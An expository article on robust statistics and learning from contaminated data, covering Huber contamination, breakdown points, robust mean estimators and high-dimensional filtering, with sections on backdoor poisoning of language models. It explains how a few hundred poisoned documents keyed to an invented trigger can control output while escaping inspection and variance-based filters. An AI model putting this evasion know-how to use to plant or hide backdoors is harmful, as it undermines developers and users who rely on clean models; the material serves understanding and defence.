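# Training on noisy, partly poisoned and unlabelled data: robust estimation and its limits

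## What does it mean to recover clean behaviour from contaminated data?

Robust learning is the part of statistics and machine learning that deals with data when some fraction of it is wrong. The subject developed around small tables of measurements, in which one misplaced decimal point could ruin an average. It now matters for large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, because developers train them on far more web text than anyone could check. Some of that text is garbled, some is mistaken, and people may have written some of it in the hope that a model would learn from it. The aim is a model that behaves as if all its training data had been clean. This can mean several things, some much easier to achieve than others.

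Most of the training discussed here uses no labels. In supervised learning, a person labels each example with the right answer, such as "spam" for an email. With unlabelled data, the developer hides part of each example, and the model learns to predict that part from the rest. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from the text before it, called the context. Developers call this stage pretraining. In post-training, they turn this predictor of web text into an assistant through fine-tuning on smaller, chosen sets of examples and reinforcement learning. Bad data can enter at either stage, but pretraining is more exposed because its data come from the public web, which outsiders can easily manipulate (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*).

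Random noise is text without a pattern, such as the output of a broken character encoding. An outlier is a data point that the clean distribution would rarely produce, whether or not anyone intended it. Poison is training data that someone planted to change what the model learns. These categories overlap, and none of them means "harmful". For example, a well-written page in a language with few speakers is an outlier in a mostly English corpus. Poison may not be an outlier, because a careful attacker can write pages that look like everybody else's.

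Attackers often poison training data to plant a backdoor, an unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, the backdoored models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

### Two models of contamination

Proving anything about bad data requires an assumption about what it may look like. Statisticians mostly fix only the contamination rate ε, which is the fraction of the training data that does not come from the clean distribution, and allow the data in that fraction to take any values. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) lists causes of contamination that range from a curator's innocent errors to deliberate poisoning, and the same theorems cover them all.

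Peter Huber introduced the older of the two standard models in 1964. Under Huber contamination, each data point comes from the clean distribution P with probability 1−ε and from an arbitrary distribution Q with probability ε, so the learner sees draws from the mixture

(1−ε)P + εQ.

In Huber's model, the adversary may choose Q with full knowledge of P, but does not see the sample and can only add bad points to it. Under strong contamination, the adversary sees the clean sample and then replaces up to a fraction ε of it with anything. The number of bad points in a sample of n is therefore at most εn, whereas under Huber's model it is random and equals εn only on average, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) defines an intermediate model, oblivious contamination, in which the adversary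 must decide which positions to corrupt, and how, before the sample is drawn.

Someone who posts poisoned pages on the web adds to the corpus but does not delete other people's pages, and rarely sees the final training set. Huber's model therefore describes web poisoning more closely than strong contamination does. Strong contamination is the more cautious assumption because it is more general, as *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) explains. The power to delete matters most for rare material, because if fewer than εn of the clean documents mention some subject, a strong adversary can replace all of them.

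### Three goals that go by the same name

Classical robust statistics tries to estimate a parameter. The clean data have a known shape, say a bell curve, and the learner wants the numbers that fix it. This often goes well. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, records a bound for one-dimensional Gaussian data: the median, together with a similarly robust measure of spread, recovers the clean bell curve to within 3ε in total variation, apart from sampling error. (Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The amount of contamination that an estimator can take before it fails altogether, its breakdown point, is a separate matter.)

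A second aim is to match clean behaviour on average, so that on typical clean inputs the model predicts what a cleanly trained model would have predicted. Benchmark scores and average test loss measure this. The most demanding aim is to match clean behaviour in every context, including those that almost never occur.

Meeting the easier goals is poor evidence of meeting the last one. If we know only that every event's estimated probability is within 3ε of the correct one, we know a lot about common events but almost nothing about what follows an event rarer than ε. This is tolerable for a bell curve, because its assumed shape lets us infer the tails from the middle. We can't assume such a simple shape for language, so what a model writes after one phrase puts no firm limit on what it writes after another.

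Researchers who study backdoors define a successful attack by the model's behaviour on both clean inputs and inputs that carry the attacker's trigger. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) measure the poisoned model's error separately on each kind of input. On triggered inputs, an error is any answer other than the one the attacker chose. They count an attack as successful only if both errors are about as low as a clean model's error on clean data, so a successful attack leaves average clean performance intact by definition.

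The difference between an average rate of contamination and a rate in each context also matters in linear regression, where the learner must find the slope that links an input to a noisy response. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the inputs are clean and a fraction ε of the responses is bad at every value of the input, the learner can find the true slope with an error that shrinks to zero as data accumulate, even if ε stays at 10%. With a single input variable, the learner keeps only the points with large inputs, where the same noise in the response affects the slope less, and fits a median regression to them. The error falls slowly, like one over the square root of log n, where n is the number of data points.

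If ε is only the average contamination rate, and the adversary may contaminate some inputs more heavily than others, the guarantee no longer holds. The best achievable error then stays proportional to ε, no matter how much data we collect. The method above fails because large inputs are rare, so an adversary limited to an average rate of ε can corrupt all of them.

Diakonikolas and colleagues give formal evidence that, even in the favourable case, no algorithm with a realistic running time can achieve the improvement when there are many input variables. Web text does not resemble the favourable case anyway, because whoever writes a page chooses both the contexts in it and what follows them.

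### The share of bad data within a context

The contamination rate within a context is the fraction of bad examples among the training examples that share that context. It follows from Huber's model in a few lines. Let x be a context and y the next token. Write P(x) for the probability of the context in clean data and P(y|x) for the probability that y follows it, and likewise for Q. The training data then contain x followed by y with probability

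(1−ε)P(x)P(y|x) + εQ(x)Q(y|x),

and they contain x, whatever follows, with probability (1−ε)P(x) + εQ(x). The bad share is the contaminated part of this total divided by the whole:

r(x) = εQ(x) / [(1−ε)P(x) + εQ(x)].

This is Bayes' rule. It gives the probability that a passage came from Q, given that it contains x. Dividing the first expression by the total gives the distribution of the next token after x in the training data, and an ideal next-token learner predicts exactly that:

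(1−r(x))P(y|x) + r(x)Q(y|x).

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) states the usual conditions under which a model's predictions should converge to the true conditional distribution: enough data, a sufficiently expressive architecture and effective optimisation. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) shows that when several datasets are blended, the predictor with the lowest loss on the blend is a weighted combination of the predictors for the separate datasets. The weights equal the blending proportions when every dataset has the same distribution of contexts, a condition that a poisoner deliberately violates.

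Suppose ε is one in a million and x is a common context, such as the opening words of a question about the capital of France. If x is as frequent in Q as in P, r(x) is also one in a million. If x is a hundred times as frequent in Q, r(x) is still only about one in ten thousand. The learner's probability for any next token differs from the clean one by at most r(x), so the difference would be too small to notice.

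If a context never occurs in the clean data, such as a nonsense string that an attacker invented, then P(x) is zero, the formula reduces to εQ(x)/εQ(x), and r(x) is 1. The contamination rate cancels, so the ideal learner predicts Q(y|x), which is whatever the attacker wrote, whether ε is one in a million or one in a trillion. Even if x does occur in the clean data, bad examples outnumber good ones once x is more than about 1/ε times as frequent in Q as in P. For example, if ε is one in a million and the trigger appears in every poisoned document and in one clean document in a billion, r(x) is about 99.9%.

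These two cases are compatible because r(x) can be large in some contexts while its mean stays small. Its mean is exactly ε over all the contexts in the training data, and at most ε/(1−ε) over the clean contexts. When ε is small, an ideal learner therefore matches clean behaviour on average without any robust method, but it can still fail completely in a context the attacker chooses.

The share also changes as a text unfolds. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) derives the same weighting for text from several sources. The weights stay mixed while more than one source could have produced the words so far, and they settle on a single source once the others become very unlikely. For example, each poisoned document of Souly and colleagues begins with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary document, continues with the trigger, and ends in gibberish. r stays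 low through the ordinary opening and jumps towards 1 at the trigger.

Random noise obeys the same formula with milder results. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) writes out the mixture for a corpus with a given share of noise. If only the noise could have produced a context, an ideal model predicts from the noise distribution alone, so r is 1 there too. But the model then only continues garbage with garbage, and the noise is spread over a vast number of strings that no user will ever type. An attacker can contaminate a corpus with the same ε but concentrate the poison on one string and then type it.

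Once the bad examples in that context match the good ones in number, no learner can do better than the ideal next-token predictor from those examples alone, because nothing in them shows which are good. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (2020) gives a regression version of this limit. An adversary who can alter inputs changes some of them from 0 to 1 and attaches responses with the sign reversed, so no method can tell whether the true coefficient is R or −R. Any remedy has to use something from outside the context, such as an assumption that links it to other contexts or knowledge of where the documents came from.

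Unlike an ideal learner, a real network has to learn that the trigger marks a separate context. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) solves a small case exactly. The clean data form two Gaussian clouds, one for each class. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points a distance α in the trigger's direction, and flips their labels. A single artificial neuron then learns to separate the classes. For small π, accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to π², so a test on clean inputs barely reveals the attack.

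How strong the trigger must be depends on what the neuron can learn. If it can only draw a straight boundary, α must grow like π to the power −1/2. If it can also learn a curved feature, that feature becomes a trigger detector, and α need only grow like π to the power −1/4. With the curved feature, an attacker who cuts the poison by a factor of 10,000 needs a trigger 10 times as strong, rather than 100 times. The attack does not succeed on every triggered input in either case, and one neuron is far simpler than a language model. Still, the result suggests that the ability to learn features, which makes a network useful, also brings it closer to treating rare contexts separately, as the ideal learner does.

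### What changes without labels

In both of these backdoor models, the attacker poisons labelled data, so a defender can check whether the labels match the inputs. In the set-up of Wang and colleagues, the attacker adds the trigger to an input and assigns the target label whatever the true class, so many of the poisoned examples have a label that doesn't match the picture. The check can fail, since some attackers poison only with correctly labelled examples. Unlabelled text doesn't allow this check. The next token is the label, and the author of the page wrote both it and the context, so when gibberish follows a strange phrase, there is no correct answer to compare it with.

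Labels also sort the data into groups. Zhao describes a family of defences that collect a network's internal activations for all the examples of one class and look for a few that stand apart from the rest along a common direction. This works best when the clean examples of a class resemble one another. A text corpus has no classes, so a defender has to decide which examples count as alike and group them before looking for outliers.

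The size of training sets also makes them hard to inspect. Those used by Souly and colleagues ran from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Reading the largest at 300 tokens a minute, without sleep, would take one person about 1,600 years. They backdoored the model trained on that set with 250 poisoned documents, which made up 0.00016% of its tokens. An inspector drawing random passages as long as the poisoned documents would read about 620,000, on average, before reaching a poisoned one.

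## How much contamination can an estimator withstand?

Nobody can read a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens, so methods that tolerate bad data without anyone having to find it would help. Statisticians understand such methods best for a much smaller problem, finding the centre of a list of numbers. An estimator, such as the mean or the median, is a rule that turns the list into an estimate.

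### Ten readings

Suppose someone measures the same object ten times and gets 9.6, 9.7, 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 and 10.4. The mean and the median are both 10. If one 10.0 is then miscopied as 1,000, the mean jumps to 109. The median, which is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth readings in order of size, moves only to 10.05. The 10% trimmed mean, which discards the lowest and highest tenths of the readings and averages the rest, also moves only to 10.05, because it discards the 1,000.

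If the 10.4 also becomes 1,000, the trimmed mean still discards only one high reading. The other enters an average of eight numbers and raises it to about 134, while the median stays at 10.05. If we keep replacing the highest remaining good reading with 1,000, the median doesn't change until half the readings are bad.

| Readings changed to 1,000 | Mean | 10% trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
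| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 109.0 | 10.05 | 10.05 |
| 2 | 208.0 | 133.8 | 10.05 |
| 4 | 405.9 | 381.2 | 10.05 |
| 5 | 504.9 | 504.9 | 505.0 |

The breakdown point puts a number on this difference. Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, defined it for distributions, and David Donoho and Peter Huber gave a version for finite samples in 1983. Take a sample x of n readings and let an adversary replace m of them with any values at all. The breakdown point of an estimator T is the smallest fraction m/n at which there is no limit to how far the estimate can move:

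ε*(T, x) = (1/n) · min{ m : sup |T(x′) − T(x)| = ∞ },

where x′ runs over all samples that differ from x in at most m readings. For our ten readings it is 1/10 for the mean, 2/10 for the 10% trimmed mean and 5/10 for the median. As the sample grows, the mean's breakdown point shrinks to zero and the trimmed mean's approaches 10%, while the median's stays at one half.

Definitions of the breakdown point differ slightly. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, uses the largest fraction of bad readings that an estimator withstands, which is zero for the mean and 4/10 for the median of ten readings. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) uses another of Donoho and Huber's versions, in which the adversary adds bad readings to a clean sample instead of replacing good ones. Adding readings resembles Huber contamination, and replacing them resembles strong contamination. For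 these three estimators, all the versions agree in large samples.

Anyone looking at the list would delete the 1,000, but an automatic rule can easily fail to do so, because bad readings also distort the statistics that the rule uses. A common rule discards anything more than three standard deviations from the mean. The single 1,000 raises the standard deviation to 313, so it lies only 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. No reading in a sample of ten can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule never discards anything from a sample of that size. With two readings of 1,000, each is only 1.9 standard deviations from the mean. Loh calls this effect masking, and notes that outliers can be hard to recognise without a fairly robust estimate to start from.

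### Why half the data is the limit

The median shares its breakdown point with a large family of estimators. An M-estimator picks the value that minimises the total penalty on the readings' deviations from it. A penalty equal to the squared deviation gives the mean, and one equal to the absolute deviation gives the median. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that an M-estimator has a breakdown point of one half if its penalty is symmetric and the penalty's slope never decreases but stays below some limit.

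No translation-equivariant estimator can do better. Translation-equivariant means that adding a constant c to every reading adds c to the estimate. This is a natural requirement, since moving the zero of the scale should shift the estimate by the same amount. *Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) proves the limit in a general form, but an example with ten readings is enough to show why it holds.

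Suppose one adversary adds c to the last five readings and another subtracts c from the first five. The second adversary's sample is the first's with c subtracted from every reading, so the two estimates differ by c, and at least one of them is c/2 or more from the original estimate. Each adversary changed only five readings, and c can be as large as we like. With c = 1,000, for example, the first adversary leaves five readings near 10 and five near 1,010, and we can't tell from the numbers which group is genuine.

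We can escape the limit by giving up equivariance. An estimator that always returns 10 never breaks down. More usefully, if we know that the true value lies between 0 and 20, we can clip any estimate to that range, which raises the breakdown point to 1, though the estimate may still be wrong by up to 20. Davies and Gather also point out that structure in the good data can help. For example, it may be possible to find a few points that lie very close to a straight line even if 99% of the data are noise. One half is therefore the limit for the worst case, in which the bad data resemble the good data.

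### Surviving contamination and being accurate

An estimate can stay finite and still be too inaccurate to use. To see how accuracy suffers, start with a very small amount of contamination. The influence function measures the effect of mixing a tiny share t of readings, all with the same value x, into a clean distribution F:

IF(x) = lim (t→0) [T((1−t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t,

where Δₓ is the distribution that always produces x. For the mean, the influence is the distance of x from the clean mean, and so has no limit. For the median it is +1/(2f) if x lies above the median and −1/(2f) if x lies below, where f is the density of the clean data at the median. For a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, that is about 1.25 in either direction. A bad reading slightly above the median therefore does as much harm as one a million times larger.

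For small ε, as Loh shows, the worst error that contamination can cause is about ε times the largest influence, so about 1.25ε for the median. The exact figure is also easy to find. Suppose that we have unlimited data from a unit-variance Gaussian centred on zero, with Huber contamination at rate ε. The adversary does most harm by putting every bad reading on the same side, say far to the right. The median b is then the point that has half of all the data to its left, and only clean readings lie there. If Φ(b) is the share of the clean Gaussian below b, this gives (1−ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, and so

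b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1−ε))).

The median's error is 0.013 standard deviations at ε = 1%, 0.14 at 10%, 0.43 at 25%, 0.97 at 40% and 2.06 at 49%, where it has still not broken down. The influence function gives a close approximation at 10% (0.125), but at 40% it gives only 0.50.

More data will not reduce the error from contamination. On clean data, the median's random error is about 1.25 standard deviations divided by the square root of the number of readings. After about 80 readings, this random error is smaller than the 0.14 standard deviations of error that 10% contamination can cause.

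Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, prove that every estimator of a Gaussian mean has a worst-case error of at least order ε, even under Huber contamination. Their argument uses two clean distributions that an adversary can make identical, so that no estimator can tell them apart. For example, if two unit-variance Gaussians have centres 0.28 apart and both curves are shrunk to 90% of their height, the area under the upper outline of the pair is 1, so the outline is itself a probability distribution. The area between each shrunken curve and the outline is 0.1, which an adversary with ε = 10% can fill.

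Two adversaries, one starting from each Gaussian, can therefore produce the same data. Any estimator behaves the same way in both cases, so in one of them its error is at least 0.14 on average. This equals the median's worst error, and Loh uses a similar pair to show that no translation-equivariant estimator has a smaller worst-case bias than the median. The contamination in this construction only fattens one side of a bell curve, so a search for extreme readings like 1,000 would not detect it.

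The floor is higher if we know less about the clean data. Diakonikolas and Kane give order ε√log(1/ε) for distributions known only to be sub-Gaussian (with tails as thin as a Gaussian's), and order √ε if we know only that the variance is bounded. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, give an example that shows where the square root comes from. For ε = 1%, suppose a quantity is 0 in 99% of cases, +10 in 0.5% and −10 in 0.5%, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. A strong adversary can change every +10 to 0, which moves the mean of the data to −0.05 and alters only about half as many points as it is allowed to. The result looks exactly like a clean sample of another quantity that never takes the value +10, so no estimator can determine which mean is right. For general ε, the gap between the two means is √ε/2.

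In that example, the rare clean values are outliers, but the mean depends on them. An estimator that discards extreme values to protect against fake values of +10 will discard the real ones too.

### The price on clean data

Robust estimators waste some information when the data are clean. Loh explains that, in large samples, an estimator's variance is the average of its squared influence over the clean data, divided by the number of readings. For a unit-variance Gaussian, this average is 1 for the mean, π/2 (about 1.57) for the median, and about 1.06 for the 10% trimmed mean. To be as precise as the mean of 100 clean readings, the median therefore needs about 157 and the trimmed mean about 106, but the trimmed mean withstands much less contamination than the median.

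Huber's 1964 estimator is another compromise. Its penalty grows with the square of small deviations and in proportion to large ones, so nearby readings count as they do in the mean, while distant ones have limited influence. The threshold between small and large deviations sets the trade-off. The estimator has the smallest worst-case variance of any M-estimator when the contamination is symmetric and the threshold is chosen to suit the contaminated fraction ε.

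A second problem arises if the clean data are skewed. The median of a list of incomes is usually well below the mean, and collecting more incomes does not close the gap. A trimmed mean has the same problem to a lesser degree. Oliveira and Resende (2023), in *Trimmed sample means for robust uniform mean estimation and regression*, note that trimming more readings gives more protection against outliers but also introduces bias.

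A robust estimator can also do better than the ordinary mean on clean data. When large values are rare but real, the mean depends heavily on how many of them the sample happens to contain. Lugosi and Mendelson compare error bounds that hold with probability 1−δ when we know only the variance σ². With n readings, the bound for the mean is of order σ/√(δn), while the best estimators achieve order σ√(log(2/δ)/n). At δ = 0.1%, leaving out constants, the first is about 32 times σ/√n and the second less than 3 times. A suitably trimmed mean achieves the better rate.

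### Guarantees for finite samples

Trimming is an old idea, but guarantees that cover both deliberate contamination and heavy tails at a stated sample size are recent. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that under strong contamination, a version of the trimmed mean has an error of at most

Cσ(√ε + √(log(1/δ)/n))

with probability at least 1−δ, where C is a fixed constant. The first term comes from the adversary and the second from chance. No estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor if we assume only a finite variance.

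Their estimator splits the readings into two halves and uses the first to set a low and a high cut-off. It moves any reading in the second half that lies beyond a cut-off to that cut-off, then averages the second half. Strictly, this is a winsorised mean, because it moves extreme readings instead of discarding them. The share beyond each cut-off is 8ε + 12 log(4/δ)/N, where N is the size of one half. With ε and δ both at 1% and 10,000 readings in each half, that is nearly 9% at each end. The analyst must know an upper limit for ε in advance, and a cautiously high guess weakens the guarantee.

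Median-of-means divides the readings at random into blocks of equal size, averages each block, and returns the median of the averages. If we split our ten readings into five pairs, a single reading of 1,000 spoils one pair, whose average is about 505, but the other four averages stay near 10 and so does their median. Two bad readings can spoil at most two pairs, which the median also withstands. Three can spoil three pairs, and then the median fails. The number of blocks must therefore be more than twice the number of bad readings. With one reading in each block, the method is the ordinary median, and with a single block it is the mean.

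de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, work out what remains of the error when data are unlimited and the adversary is strong. The table gives the order of this error in units of the standard deviation, without constants.

| Clean distribution | Best possible | Trimmed mean | Median-of-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite variance only | √ε | √ε | √ε |
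| Sub-Gaussian | ε√log(1/ε) | ε√log(1/ε) | ε^(2/3) |
| Gaussian | ε | ε√log(1/ε) | ε |

At ε = 1%, the middle row gives about 0.02 for the trimmed mean and 0.05 for median-of-means. The difference comes from the block size. With m readings in a block, bad readings can spoil up to a fraction εm of the blocks, which moves the median of the averages by about ε√m standard deviations. Smaller blocks reduce this error. But if the clean data are lopsided, small blocks have lopsided averages, whose median differs from the true mean by about 1/m. The two errors balance at about ε^(2/3) each, when m is about ε^(−2/3). Gaussian data are symmetric, so the second error vanishes and small blocks are best.

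Under the finite-variance guarantee, extra data stop helping once n exceeds roughly log(2/δ)/ε, which is about 530 readings when ε and δ are both 1%. The proofs also cover only contamination levels well below one half. De Juan and Mazuelas's proof covers contamination up to 40%, and they cite a limit of 13% for the trimmed mean. These limits are more useful than the breakdown point to anyone who needs an accurate answer, because the error has a proven bound within them. They apply to estimating one number at a time, and in many dimensions the obvious extensions of the median can do much worse.

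### What the breakdown point leaves out

The breakdown point is the share of contaminated data at which an estimate can go to infinity, but most users would mind a far smaller error. In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) instead ask what share of the data an adversary must change to move an estimate by a set amount. In our original ten readings, an adversary who replaces the lowest values with huge ones can move the median by 0.05 with one replacement, 0.15 with two, 0.25 with three and 0.35 with four. If an error of 0.2 matters, the median fails at 30% contamination, although its breakdown point is 50%.

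A language model's output is a set of probabilities between 0 and 1, which cannot go to infinity, so by the literal definition it never breaks down, even if poison changes the probability of some word from almost 0 to almost 1. Davies and Gather mention a similar case, the chance of success in repeated yes-or-no trials, for which estimators can reach a breakdown point of 1. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* recommends following the spirit of the definition, and describes breakdown as the point at which contamination could make an estimate totally uninformative. This is a better test for a model, but we still have to say which estimate we mean.

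Suppose a laboratory has a million instruments, each of which takes ten readings of the same object, and someone replaces all ten readings from one instrument. The overall contamination rate is one in a million, and the median of all ten million readings hardly moves. But the contamination rate for that instrument is 100%, so whoever replaced its readings also chose its median. The overall median's breakdown point of one half does not protect someone who relies on that instrument.

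A backdoored language model's average behaviour can likewise be intact while the attacker controls what it writes after the trigger.

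## What changes when the data have thousands of dimensions?

The median and the trimmed mean estimate one number at a time. A language model encodes a piece of text as a vector of several thousand numbers, so estimating the average of many such vectors requires estimating thousands of means. If each coordinate is estimated separately, errors that are negligible in one coordinate can add up to a large error in the whole vector.

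### Outliers at an ordinary distance

In a standard Gaussian with 10,000 dimensions, each coordinate independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A point's squared distance from the centre is the sum of its 10,000 squared coordinates. Each squared coordinate averages 1, so the sum is about 10,000 and the distance is about 100. The distance varies little, and more than 99% of points lie between 98 and 102 from the centre.

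Suppose an adversary turns 1% of the data into outliers and puts them all at the point whose coordinates all equal 1. That point is also 100 from the centre. Its coordinates look ordinary too, since each is only one standard deviation above the mean. But the outliers all pull in the same direction, so together they move the mean by 1% of 100, which is 1. (Exact copies would be easy to spot. The adversary can avoid them by giving each outlier a shift of 0.8 in every coordinate plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. This keeps the distance near 100 and still moves the mean by 0.8.)

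An error of 1 is large here, since the mean of 100 million clean points would have a random error of only about 0.01. Two standard Gaussians whose centres are 1 apart have a total variation distance of 0.38, so a learner with this error would get the probability of some events wrong by 38 percentage points.

Discarding distant points does not help. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that a limit tight enough to exclude such outliers would also exclude many clean points. The outliers are slightly closer to the contaminated mean than the clean points are, at a distance of 99 compared with 100. In d dimensions, this attack moves the mean by ε√d, so the same 1% of bad data does more harm as the dimension grows.

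The obvious extensions of the median do no better. The table shows the error that each estimator makes in this example with unlimited data.

| Estimator | Error |
|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 |
| Geometric median | 1.01 |
| 10% trimmed mean of each coordinate | 1.25 |
| Median of each coordinate | 1.27 |
| Tukey median | at most 0.025 |

The outliers move the median of each coordinate by about 0.0127, which is close to the best any estimator could achieve for that coordinate alone. But 10,000 errors of this size combine to √10,000 × 0.0127, or 1.27. Trimming each coordinate fails because the outliers' value of 1 is not extreme enough to trim.

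The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Each data point pulls it with the same force, whatever its distance, which limits the effect of a single outlier. In 10,000 dimensions, the clean points lie in all directions and their pulls almost cancel. If the estimate drifts 1 unit from the centre, the clean points pull it back with only a hundredth of the force they would have if they all pulled in the same direction. Poisoned points making up 1% of the data can match that force by all pulling the other way.

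### Accurate but too slow to compute

John Tukey proposed a better generalisation of the median in 1975. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data that a flat cut through the point can leave on one side, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. In one dimension it is the ordinary median. In many dimensions it lies close to the median of the data along every direction, including the direction that the outliers share, so small errors in the coordinates cannot add up to a large one.

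Lugosi and Mendelson cite a result by Chen, Gao and Ren for Gaussian data with a variance of 1 in every direction. Under Huber contamination, the Tukey median's error is at most

C(√(d/n) + √(log(1/δ)/n) + ε)

with probability at least 1−δ, where C is a fixed constant. The dimension appears only in the first term, which is the random error that even clean data would leave. No estimator can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

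The deepest point is hard to find because the cut can turn in so many directions. Computing the Tukey median is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a related method that reaches the same accuracy by taking a median along each of a large set of directions and combining the results. Its running time grows like 2^d, which has more than 3,000 digits when d = 10,000. Lugosi and Mendelson's multivariate trimmed mean, which needs only a finite variance, also takes exponential time. Fast approximations to the Tukey median exist, but they become less accurate as the dimension rises.

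For decades, statisticians therefore had to choose between estimators that they could compute and estimators that stayed accurate in many dimensions.

### The filter

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, removed most of this conflict with an algorithm that looks for the combined effect of the outliers instead of judging points one by one. They call it a filter. In its simplest form, for Gaussian data with a variance of 1 in every direction, it works as follows:

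1. Discard any points much further out than clean data would reach.
2. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining points, and find the direction in which they vary most (the matrix's top eigenvector).
3. If the variance in that direction is close to what clean data would show, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, project every point onto that direction. Find a distance from the mean beyond which there are far more points than clean data would produce, remove the points beyond it, and go back to step 2.

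In the example, step 1 removes nothing important. Step 2 finds the direction that the outliers share. The clean data have a variance of 1 along this direction, but the contaminated data have a variance of about 100. When the filter projects the points onto it, the clean ones land within about 6 of the true centre, even in a sample of 100 million, and the outliers all land at 100. A cut-off between the two removes every outlier and no clean points. On the second pass, the largest variance is about 1.02, which is within the normal random variation for a sample of this size, and the filter returns a mean with an error of about 0.01.

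Clean points and outliers usually overlap, so the filter can't avoid removing some clean points. Diakonikolas and Kane show how to choose the cut-off so that at least two thirds of the points removed in each pass are outliers. Over the whole run, the filter removes at most half as many clean points as there are outliers. Every pass leaves the data cleaner, and in experiments on real data a few passes were typically enough.

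### Why a shifted mean leaves a trace

The filter depends on a link between the mean and the variance. Suppose that the outliers, a fraction ε of the data, move the mean by s in some direction. For such a small group to do this, its members must lie s/ε away in that direction on average. Their average squared distance is then at least (s/ε)², so they add at least

ε(s/ε)² = s²/ε

to the variance in that direction. In the example, s is 1 and ε is 0.01, which gives the extra variance of 100. A shift of 0.1 would add 1 and so double the variance, while a shift of 0.03 would add only 0.09.

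Conversely, if the variance exceeds 1 by no more than λ in any direction, the outliers have moved the mean by at most about √(ελ). A computer can check this quickly, because a standard calculation finds the direction of largest variance without trying the directions one by one. Researchers have since used the same check to filter the gradients that train a model and to look for signs of backdoors in a network's activations.

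A complete proof must also allow for clean points that a strong adversary or the filter may have removed. Suppose an adversary deletes the most extreme 1% of a Gaussian sample along some direction, counting both tails. The variance in that direction falls from 1 to about 0.92. The adversary can then add outliers that bring the variance back up to 1 and move the mean by almost 0.03, leaving no excess variance for the filter to detect.

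The proof therefore requires the clean sample to be stable. This means that if we remove any ε of the clean points, then in every direction the mean of the rest stays within η of the true mean, and the variance stays within η²/ε of 1. For a stable sample, Diakonikolas and Kane prove that the error of the contaminated mean is at most a constant times

η + √(ελ).

For a large enough Gaussian sample, η is of order ε√log(1/ε). Once the filter has reduced λ to order η²/ε, the second term is no larger than the first, and further filtering would gain little.

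The filter doesn't need to find every outlier. Suppose the adversary scatters a million outliers, 1% of a sample of 100 million, in random directions at distance 100. They may be impossible to tell apart from clean points, but the filter can safely leave them in because their effects on the mean mostly cancel, and together they move it by only about 0.001.

Outliers that barely affect the mean can still matter for other purposes. Souly and colleagues backdoored their largest model with poison that made up 0.00016% of its training tokens. If the same share of our points lay 100 units from the centre in a single direction, they would move the mean by 0.00016 and add 0.016 to the variance in that direction. The filter could stop on its first pass and return an accurate mean while keeping every outlier.

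### What the filter guarantees and what it assumes

If the clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction and tails no thicker than a Gaussian's, the filter achieves an error of order ε√log(1/ε) with order d/ε² points. Ignoring constants, for ε = 1% in 10,000 dimensions that means an error of about 0.02 with 100 million points. If the analyst knows only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, the error is of order σ√ε, or 0.1σ for the same ε, and about a million points are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. In both cases, the error caused by contamination does not depend on the dimension.

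*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) extended the 2016 paper's approach to such weaker assumptions. If only the variance is bounded, clean data may have thick tails, so no fixed cut-off reliably separates clean points from outliers. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a randomised filter for this case. It takes the most extreme fraction ε of the points along the direction of largest variance and removes each with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the mean. On average, this removes at least as many outliers as clean points.

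The filter's most demanding assumption is that we know how much clean data should vary. Suppose the 10,000-dimensional points are encoded documents, and 1% of them are genuine pages in a second language, all displaced by 100 in the same direction. These pages add as much variance as the adversary's outliers, so a filter set for a variance of 1 will delete them. To keep them, an analyst has to allow for a standard deviation of 10 in that direction. The guarantee of order σ√ε then allows an error of about 1, which is no better than the plain mean's error in the original example.

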